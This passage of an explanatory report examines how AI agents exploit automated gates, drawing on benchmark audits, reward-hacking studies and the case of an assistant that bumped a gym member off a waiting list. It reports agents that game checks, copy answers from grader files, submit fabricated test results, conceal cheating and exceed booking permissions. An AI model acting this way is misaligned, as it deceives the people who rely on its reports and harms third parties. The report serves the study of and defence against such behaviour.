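Patching worked better on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of patching and searching again for exploits cut the exploitable share of their tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These benchmarks already had features such as strong isolation between the submission and the scorer. Some of the others ran both in the same process, so a submission could get around almost any patch to the scoring code. Wang and colleagues think only a redesign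 would fix those benchmarks.

The zeros mean only that BenchJack had stopped finding exploits. A stronger model might still find some.

### Test suites that accept wrong repairs

Audits of code-training environments clearly show the effect of a stronger model. Companies train coding models on programming tasks by rewarding any repair that passes the task's tests. If the tests accept a wrong repair, training reinforces it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write repairs that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. Rajan ran each repair and compared its behaviour with that of the reference fix.

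Claude Sonnet 4 got 25 of its 127 repairs past the tests, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the supposed exploits were just the reference fix, leaving 11 tasks (22.4%) where the tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same instructions and tests, found such repairs on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Such a repair is not always wrong, since it may differ only on an input that nobody cares about. Counting only differences on inputs that the task description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

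Some wrong repairs had already ended up in training data. Rajan checked 873 repairs that had passed their tests and that other researchers had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. On an input described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be plainly wrong. One of them special-cased the exact input that the test used. Two further model reviews broadly agreed, but no person checked the labels.

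On more recent benchmarks, one attempt per task was enough to find exploitable tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 had already spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific work, a team of attacking agents passed none of 61 tasks. How easily agents find exploits therefore depends on the gate as well as the model.

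Rajan's attempts to close these loopholes automatically also show that closing a loophole can hurt honest submitters. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of them rejected the reference fix. An operator who installed the tests without checking them would have blocked exploits but also rejected correct submissions.

### Hidden code

BenchJack could read all of a benchmark's code, but a submitter to an insurer or employer usually can't. In Rajan's main experiment, the model saw part of the reference fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. When Rajan hid this, Sonnet 5.5's success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0% of tasks. The share of its passing "exploits" that were actually the reference fix, and therefore correct repairs, rose from 4% to 31%. When a fix is short, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to write a correct fix. The model saw the tests in both versions,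 so this experiment provides little evidence about gates that conceal their checks.

Keeping the source code secret does not help much if submitters can obtain the compiled program. Bajaj and colleagues gave an agent a tool that reconstructs readable code from compiled programs, and it found a real flaw in a driver whose source Apple does not publish. In one run, the tool was unintentionally unavailable, so the agent switched to a cruder one and still found problems.

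In the same study, agents found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and diagnosed a difficult one in several hours without help. Turning that flaw into a working exploit was harder and still required a person. The agent failed for two days to get past one of the kernel's defences, until a human expert found a way around it. The discovery cost should include such help, and a day of an expert's time could easily cost more than the model use.

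An agent can't examine the program behind a gate that runs only on the operator's server. It can read any rules the operator has published, guess the rest and practice against that guess, and probe the gate itself. All the costs in the following comparison come from agents that had the gate's code or a private copy of the gate, so finding a loophole of similar difficulty in a hidden gate would probably cost more.

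### What a finding has cost

Besides the smart-contract study and Rajan's audit, two sets of measurements come from security research on ordinary software. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents ten programs known to contain flaws, told the agents where to start, and counted a success when an agent made the program crash. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, without knowing what it would find. The table shows the cost per finding. In all but the last two rows, this includes only model use on targets chosen in advance.

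| What the agents searched | Model | Total cost | Findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for 50 software repairs | Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.43 | 11 | $0.13 |
| Ten flawed programs, cheapest agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.58 | 10 | $0.86 |
| Ten flawed programs, Codex agent | GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | 8 | $2.68 |
| Ten flawed programs, most expensive agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $49.34 | 5 | $9.87 |
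| 2,849 smart contracts | GPT-5 | $3,476 | 2 | $1,738 |
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen | A few hundred dollars |

What counts as a finding varies by row. A crash can be useless to a criminal, whereas an exploit in the smart-contract study had to make money.

The cost of finding an exploit depends heavily on whether the searcher knows that a flaw exists. Each smart-contract run cost only $1.22, but GPT-5 succeeded on two of 2,849 contracts, so the average cost per success was $1,738. Xiao and colleagues note that most of the money went to runs that found nothing, and that an attacker could save much of it by choosing targets better. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two successes. A 95% interval for the expected number of successes runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the cost per success between roughly $480 and $14,000.

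The two exploits brought in $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109. One was worth about $2,500, and the other was worth less than the average cost of finding an exploit. Four days after the agent found the less valuable flaw, somebody else independently exploited it in the real contract and took about $1,000.

The cost of a single successful run can greatly understate the cost of finding a flaw. On OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that lets an outsider crash the machine, cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues could not know in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. A few hundred more runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws.

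The software that turns a model into an agent also affects cost. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the cheapest and most expensive agents used the same model, yet the most expensive cost more than eleven times as much per success. It cut off its history crudely, which may have made it repeat work. Across all four agents, 60.4% of the tokens went on understanding the code and working out how to trigger a flaw. Lu and colleagues built a tool that records this reasoning, and it reduced total costs by 18% for one agent and 24% for another without lowering their success rates. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

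Better models also reduce the cost. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70.2%. Newer models can also complete steps at which older ones nearly always failed. In a test on Firefox crashes that had already been found, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, and Mythos Preview produced 181 in 250 trials. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that the test removed some of the browser's defences and that nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the result. It also reports that turning a known Linux kernel flaw into an exploit that gave full control of the machine cost less than $2,000 in model use.

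In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) review the public evidence on AI agents that find software flaws. They conclude that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and fix flaws in real software without human intervention. Within months, models that anyone can download and run could find and confirm flaws with comparable independence. A company that restricts access to its best model can therefore delay cheap discovery but probably can't prevent it. Many of the claims in the review come from the organisations that built the systems, and the review has not yet been peer reviewed. Its count of public records, which is independent of those claims, shows that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

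In the insurance example, if finding the loophole cost $1,738, the agent would break even at 18 claims, compared with 400 for the fraudster working by hand. If the search cost $9.87, the first claim would cover it.

### Law and tax

Software flaws are unusually easy to confirm because a tester can see whether the program crashes. Carlini and colleagues had a tool that distinguished real memory errors from false ones almost perfectly. Legal arguments have no such test. If someone has to check each candidate at a cost of v, the expected discovery cost becomes (a + v)/s, and v can be much larger than a.

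In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known American tax-minimisation strategies from public records. Each took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to set out and verify, and many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. The researchers then gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal of each strategy, and asked the models to devise a strategy themselves.

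An expert judged 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview fully workable, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A strategy could count as workable without matching a known one. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new, and the *Tax Notes* article later described it as a first. But the researchers had helped the models considerably by selecting the few relevant pages of law from hundreds of thousands.

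At o1-preview's rate, a workable strategy takes 3.3 attempts on average. If an expert charging $1,000 an hour needed three hours (an invented figure) to check each attempt, each workable strategy would cost about $9,800, almost all of it for the expert. Using another model as the checker would be far cheaper, but the models in the study accepted too many flawed strategies. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of 36 known strategies to make the strategy unworkable, OpenAI's o3 still classified 12 as legally viable, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.

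A "viable" strategy has a reasonable basis in law, which may be enough to avoid penalties even if a court would reject it. A taxpayer can profit from a viable strategy that is wrong if nobody audits it. But these altered strategies were not even viable, so a client who trusted the models could have owed penalties as well as the tax.

A simulation can take over some of the checking. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) let virtual taxpayers explore a formal model of tax law and looked for unusually profitable sequences of actions. This offline rehearsal exposed a loophole in their test case. Their main difficulty was turning the legal text into code, which even the larger language models they tried did not do well enough. The method avoided much of the lawyer's work after the search but required more of it beforehand.

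Models did worse at finding flaws in legislation when they had no goal to guide them. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) borrows its term from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. A legal zero-day must be a new discovery, come from outside the legal system, take effect without a court case, cause serious disruption and take weeks or months to fix. The paper's main example is the Australian crisis of 2017, when many politicians discovered that they held a second citizenship and that a clause from 1901 barred them from Parliament. The deputy prime minister had to leave office, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

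Sadler and Sherburn tested whether models could find such flaws by asking lawyers to plant them in real legislation. One lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions, so that conduct the act was meant to prohibit became legal. Each model received the original law and the altered version and had to identify the serious problem. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10.00% of the time, and the worst, o4-mini, 1.85%. The 95% intervals for all six include zero, so the ranking means little. The most expensive set of runs cost $93, which suggests that the price of running the models was not the main obstacle.

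The test was easier than real legal work in some ways, because lawyers had shortened the texts and the model could compare two versions. It was harder in another way, because only the planted flaw counted as a correct answer, whereas a real body of law may contain many loopholes and a searcher needs to find only one.

These legal results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview shows how quickly such scores can become outdated, at least for software. But someone would still have to pay to check even a much better model's legal arguments, unless the model could also tell sound arguments from bad ones. For many automated gates, checking costs almost nothing. A fraudster already knows that the claim is false, and the insurer's decision shows whether it passed.

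## Do agents exploit gates without being told to?

BenchJack searched for loopholes because its designers built it to. Agents also exploit gates when they are given only a goal, such as getting a claim approved.

Agents exploit gates partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. As an invented example, suppose 90 of 100 attempts are honest and 18 of those succeed, while the other 10 use a loophole and all succeed. The loophole accounts for 10% of the attempts but 36% of the successes (10 of 28), so training will make it more common. On an easier task, where 81 of the 90 honest attempts succeed, the loophole would account for only 11% of the successes (10 of 91), and training would hardly favour it.

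Training gives an agent a habit of trying things until a check passes. The agent keeps this habit after training, even though nobody then rewards it for getting an expense claim approved, and a loophole may take fewer steps than the honest route. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Specification gaming is the broader term for meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose.

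### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Each model worked in a sealed environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and file access, and had 15 minutes per task. Its instructions were to complete the task and save the results in a given location, with no mention of cheating or monitoring. The tasks involved processing data, analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. A program outside the environment checked the answers, and fixed rules flagged six kinds of exploit in the record of the model's actions.

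In one task, the agent had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which took about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found an index file that belonged to the grader and copied the answer in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never opened the required trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up test results. At a real gate, accepting this second submission would be a wrongful approval. The first case is less clear because the copied answer was correct, and Thaman counts it as both a success and an exploit.

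The table gives the exploit rates of seven of the models on the standard tasks and on harder versions.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks more than 20 times as often as V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not always produce high exploit rates. The two Claude 4.5 models committed no detected exploits on the standard tasks, although Thaman describes reinforcement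 learning as one component of their training.

The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same loopholes. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The pattern across all the models is statistically significant, but the increases for the Claude models are too small to be significant on their own.

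Rates also rose when Thaman joined the steps into longer chains, with a sharp jump at the fifth step. The grader checked this step, unlike the earlier ones, against hidden data, so the agent could no longer test its own work. Many submitters at real gates also cannot tell beforehand whether an honest submission will pass.

Protecting the grader's files, checking formats more strictly and verifying each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. Reading an agent's written reasoning would help only partly, because only 72% of exploits by models that showed their reasoning came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

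### The OWE-Bench audit

Newer models attempted few exploits in a test with better defences. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. Every model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. A separate system graded the finished work on hidden cases.

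Language models reviewed the record of every trial, and people checked each finding before it counted. An exploit attempt counted if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work, for example by altering the grading machinery, recovering hidden answers or exploiting a gap between the task and its checks. Failed attempts and attempts that the agent later reversed also counted. The agent did not have to admit the exploit in its reasoning, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models.

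Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. They left out eleven borderline cases, such as briefly editing a local build script or taking measurements with an altered copy of a checker. If each of those came from a different trial, including them would raise the rate to 1.7%. In ten of the 38, which were less clear-cut, the agents submitted programs that returned stored example parts instead of reconstructing new ones from drawings. Without those, the rate falls to 1.0%. Cole and colleagues recorded ambiguous specification gaming and false claims of success separately, so their count is probably narrower than Thaman's, whose rules flag any reading of the grader's private files.

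Tampering with the grader never raised a score, and only eight attempts earned any reward. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with 11 attempts in 208 trials (5.3%), and seven of those attempts were on a single task. Weak models did not always make more attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored poorly but had no counted attempts.

The 1.3% rate comes from tasks that were unusually hard to exploit. While building them, Cole and colleagues instructed agents to attack each one, including with access to the grader's source code, and three human reviewers had to approve each task.

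### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time.

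METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Scoring the same attempts as successes gave over 270 hours, roughly 24 times as long. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks. METR must therefore have marked every attempt on those tasks as cheating, which fits Thaman's finding that harder work leads to more exploits. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

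If nobody had read the logs, an automated gate would have recorded every successful cheat as a success. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the same model might behave quite differently when someone uses it to file insurance claims.

### The fitness class

In August 2026, ABC News reported a case from ordinary use in Australia. A man identified as Andrew asked an AI assistant to book his gym classes, and it booked them months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate websites and other services, with Anthropic's Claude as the model.

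Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him up. It removed the person in first place, then reported that it could not put them back. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* says that Andrew took first place, but Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes a message in which the assistant said he had moved from fourth to third. The gym's website displayed booking limits that the system behind it did not enforce, and the system never checked whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Andrew then had the assistant report the flaw to the software supplier.

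The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, called this specification gaming. Its notice relies on the ABC report and does not mention a separate investigation. Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. If the account is accurate, the early bookings are the clearer example of an unprompted exploit, because his question about the waiting list could be taken as an invitation to jump the queue, although he had not asked the assistant to remove anyone.

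Axios published *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* shortly after OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The article observes that in such cases people set the goal and the agents improvised the means.

### Do laboratory rates overstate the problem?

Unprompted exploits are probably rarer at ordinary gates than in Thaman's tests, because most real submissions are honest and can pass without a loophole. Suppose agents send an insurer 10,000 claims, of which 9,500 meet the terms of the policy. If the agents exploit a loophole for a tenth of the other 500, the insurer pays 50 false claims. That is only 0.5% of all claims, but it is a tenth of the claims the gate is meant to stop. Like the agents filing those 500 claims, Andrew's assistant faced obstacles, in its case a limit and a waiting list.

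Agents may also have become more restrained, though newer models are not reliably better behaved. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse to do what Andrew's assistant did. Nobody has said which version of Claude that assistant used. The low rates in OWE-Bench give Steinberger's claim some support, but GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than every model in Thaman's test and still cheated a lot.

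Ordinary gates can also be much weaker than the ones in these tests. Cole and colleagues had agents attack their tasks before using the tasks in the study, whereas the gym's software lacked a basic check on cancellations. An operator usually sees only what an agent submitted, while laboratory auditors can read everything it did. The gym case became public because the assistant described its actions and Andrew told a reporter. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection.

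The laboratory percentages therefore cannot predict the rate at a particular gate. The rate should be far below 13.9% at a well-protected insurer that receives mostly valid claims. It could be higher than that if a gate is weakly protected and many submitters are ineligible, and the operator might not notice.

### Penalties for people who did not know

In the profit formula, the expected penalty qF discourages a submitter who knows about the exploit. A user who doesn't know that an agent is exploiting a gate cannot weigh that penalty. It can still make the user choose an agent more carefully or check its work, but only if the law punishes carelessness as well as intent.

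Criminal law often requires more than carelessness. IBTimes UK identifies three offences in Australia's Criminal Code that cover conduct like the assistant's, with maximum sentences of up to ten years. For each, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised, but Andrew had only asked for a place in a class. IBTimes UK mentions no charges. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. According to law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), no court has considered how to prove intent when an AI program causes the intrusion.

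A deliberate fraudster could exploit this by blaming the agent. In the insurance example, if the excuse worked nine times in ten, the expected penalty would fall from $100 to $10 per claim and the margin would rise from $99.50 to $189.50. California has tried to block the excuse. PYMNTS reports that a state law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the harm on it. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent where an offence requires it.

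### Who might be liable?

An agent cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, so someone else has to be responsible. Solicitors Journal found no court case that directly settles who that should be.

The user is the most obvious person to hold liable when an agent sends a false claim. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement in 2026 on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. The law firm Freshfields explains that the user or developer would be liable for deceit only if they intended someone to believe the false statement and either intended the AI to produce it or were reckless about its truth. Recklessness could matter a good deal here, because someone who sends hundreds of claims without reading them, knowing that agents sometimes invent things, has a weaker excuse than someone whose agent makes one unexpected mistake.

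A claim against the developer would more likely rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, says a claimant might also argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails or did not ask for human approval before high-stakes actions. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK taskforce expects developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms. But each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, and a developer whose model has a record of cheating in tests may find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

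The operator usually bears the loss first, because it has already paid the claim or given away the place. It might also have to answer to customers harmed by a missing check, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate does not determine who pays, but it advises operators to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly, and advises users to have a person review what their agents do.

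Operators may have an easier case if they can show that the agent had no permission to access their system. In March 2026, a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reports that the court considered the customers' permission insufficient because Amazon had not authorised the agent. The ruling is preliminary, and the case concerned access rather than false submissions.

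An earlier American case suggests that a warning can help. PYMNTS recounts that an appeals court found the company Power Ventures liable after it got around Facebook's technical blocks despite a letter telling it to stop. An operator that detects an exploit could likewise write to the submitter, who could then hardly claim ignorance if the submissions continued. Andrew learned of the flaw from his assistant, so he would have had little excuse if he then asked it to remove the next person on the list. But if an agent reports only that a claim succeeded, and the operator notices nothing, the user may still not know about the exploit after five hundred claims.

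## How far can one exploit be repeated?

A submitter can repeat an exploit if the gate treats the five-hundredth submission like the first and nobody recognises the submissions as copies. The exploit can also spread to other institutions that use the same software or a similar model. AI agents make copies harder to recognise because they can write each submission differently at almost no cost.

### The same verdict for different submissions

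Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may score the same résumé differently on two occasions, because it usually picks its words partly at random. This randomness gives a gate only limited protection. Suppose a model approves a certain kind of false cover letter 60% of the time. A submitter who sends 1,000 of them gets about 600 approvals. If the gate allows repeated attempts and their outcomes are independent, someone who tries up to three times succeeds 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936).

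Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which found that roughly half the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Trying again can therefore work with people as well. But Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one human reviewer does not transfer to the others, whereas a trick that works on a model can work everywhere that institutions use that model. They may overstate how independent people are, since many reviewers could share a weakness for confident prose, but human reviewers are still not identical in the way that copies of a model are.

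Exact copies are easy to block, so whoever sent the 1.3 million templated comments on net neutrality in 2017 varied the wording. An agent can also vary the content, giving each false insurance claim a different accident, repair shop and style of complaint.

The exploit still works after these changes only if the loophole does not depend on the parts that change. For example, a new photograph of an old receipt gets past the expense checker, but it would fail if the software also compared the merchant, date and amount with earlier claims.

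### Why correlation matters

Suppose an insurer receives n false claims in a year, and each has the same chance p of passing. The insurer can expect np wrongful approvals, whether or not the verdicts are related. The spread around that average depends heavily on whether they are:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on any two claims. It is 0 if one verdict gives no information about another, and 1 if the claims all pass or all fail together. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent verdicts. The bracket accounts for pairs of claims. There are n(n − 1) pairs, counting each in both orders, and each adds ρp(1 − p).

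If an insurer receives 10,000 false claims and each has a 1% chance of approval, it will wrongly approve 100 on average. If the verdicts are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If the correlation between any two verdicts (ρ) is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 223.

A single loophole can produce a correlation of that size. Suppose that in five years out of six the software has no loophole and stops every false claim, while in the sixth it has one that lets through 6% of them. The insurer still averages 100 wrongful approvals a year, but it has none in the good years and about 600 in the bad one. If each claim is worth $400, the loss averages $40,000 a year but is about $240,000 in the bad year. After five good years, the insurer might reasonably believe that its software makes no mistakes.

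When verdicts are correlated, the number of wrongful approvals varies widely relative to its average, even over many claims. A million false claims produce an average of 10,000 wrongful approvals. The standard deviation is about 100, or 1% of the average, if the verdicts are independent. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, it is about 22,000, still more than twice the average.

The formula also treats n as fixed, but fraudsters who notice that claims are passing will send more. If they sent ten times as many in the year with the loophole, the insurer would pay about 6,000 false claims that year, and the annual average over six years would rise from 100 to 1,000. When fraudsters respond this way, correlation increases the expected loss as well as the spread.

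### One model behind many gates

If many insurers buy the same claims software, fraudsters can use a loophole in it against all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan study this kind of reliance on one algorithm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field if they all contain the same crop. Computer security researchers have long used the same comparison.

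When many insurers use the same vendor's software, it can be profitable to search for loopholes that would be too expensive to find for one insurer alone. Suppose a difficult loophole costs $20,000 to find, and a fraudster can send each small insurer 20 false claims before the insurer notices. At the agent's margin of $99.50 per claim from the earlier insurance example, 20 claims bring in $1,990, far less than the cost of the search. But if 1,000 small insurers use the same software, the fraudster pays the $20,000 once and makes about $1.97 million after that cost. The fraudster needs only 202 claims to break even, or roughly one claim at every fifth insurer. No insurer would see anything unusual at that volume, although the vendor might if it compared claims across its customers.

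Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even when nobody exploits it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the candidate the algorithm ranked second, even if that ranking is far too high, whereas ranking the candidates itself would provide an independent assessment. Under two conditions that common ranking models satisfy, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but the two firms would hire better people in total if neither used it.

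This model has a single vendor and no applicants who game the ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about a related hiring market. It proves a tight limit on how much welfare the market can lose, and finds that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". That result concerns the total value of the matches, so we can infer little from it about a loophole that thousands of submitters can use.

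### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using different models could protect institutions, but only if those models have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

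Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and designs. An institution that switches to a more accurate model may therefore find that its model's mistakes become more similar to those of other institutions' models.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since models with nothing else in common might all choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. The cause hardly matters to someone planning an exploit, because a false claim plausible enough to mislead every model is as useful as one that exploits their shared training.

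Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés and jobs, and rated 450 of them by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This may overstate how similar the models are, because an unusual human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job.

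In a further simulation, firms made offers and each could hire one person. When firms had unrelated preferences, an applicant who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. A shared model therefore makes indiscriminate mass applications less useful, because a résumé it rejects at one firm will be rejected at the others. With an exploit, each extra application becomes more useful, because a résumé that wrongly passes at one firm will pass at the others too.

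*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined where this similarity comes from. The study compared the base versions of ten models from different companies, which have only learned to predict text, with the post-trained versions, which the companies have trained further to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose which of two candidates to call for an interview, across 76 occupations. The post-trained models made much more similar choices. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

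Bone and colleagues attribute most of the agreement to qualifications such as skills and college major, which the post-trained models judged better. This helps employers as long as the résumés are true. If all the models reward the same listed skills, an applicant who invents those skills should do better with all of them. The study did not test false résumés, but it found a shared bias. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely on average to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten.

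These figures make it implausible that ρ in the variance formula is zero for gates that use language models, but they don't measure ρ. Measuring it would require the verdicts on false submissions at real gates, and operators rarely know which submissions were false. Even a small ρ matters, because a ρ of 0.05 made the standard deviation in the insurance example 22 times as large.

### Unsound papers and AI reviewers

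The studies of correlated errors used ordinary questions and résumés, whereas *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same kinds of deception would work repeatedly on AI reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers on 25 topics without running any experiments, inventing all the results. Each paper used one or all of five strategies for making weak work look strong, with about 100 papers per strategy.

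Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers, and their average score determined whether each paper was accepted. To set two realistic thresholds for acceptance, Jiang and colleagues ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the stricter threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real submissions that reached the more lenient threshold had an estimated chance of at least 50% of acceptance by the conference's human reviewers.

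| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, lenient threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
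| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The widely quoted 82% acceptance rate is for the best strategy at the lenient threshold. At the stricter threshold, even the worst strategy did about as well as a typical real submission to the conference. Combining all five strategies worked less well than claiming extraordinary improvements alone, and it raised more suspicion.

The reviewers often raised integrity concerns about a paper and approved it anyway. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the range was 50% to 100%. When Jiang and colleagues asked the reviewers to state whether each paper was fabricated, the share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%.

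An operator could reject every paper that a reviewer flags, but this would also reject many papers by honest authors. In a test on 50 fabricated and 50 real papers, o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated ones and 44.9% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing.

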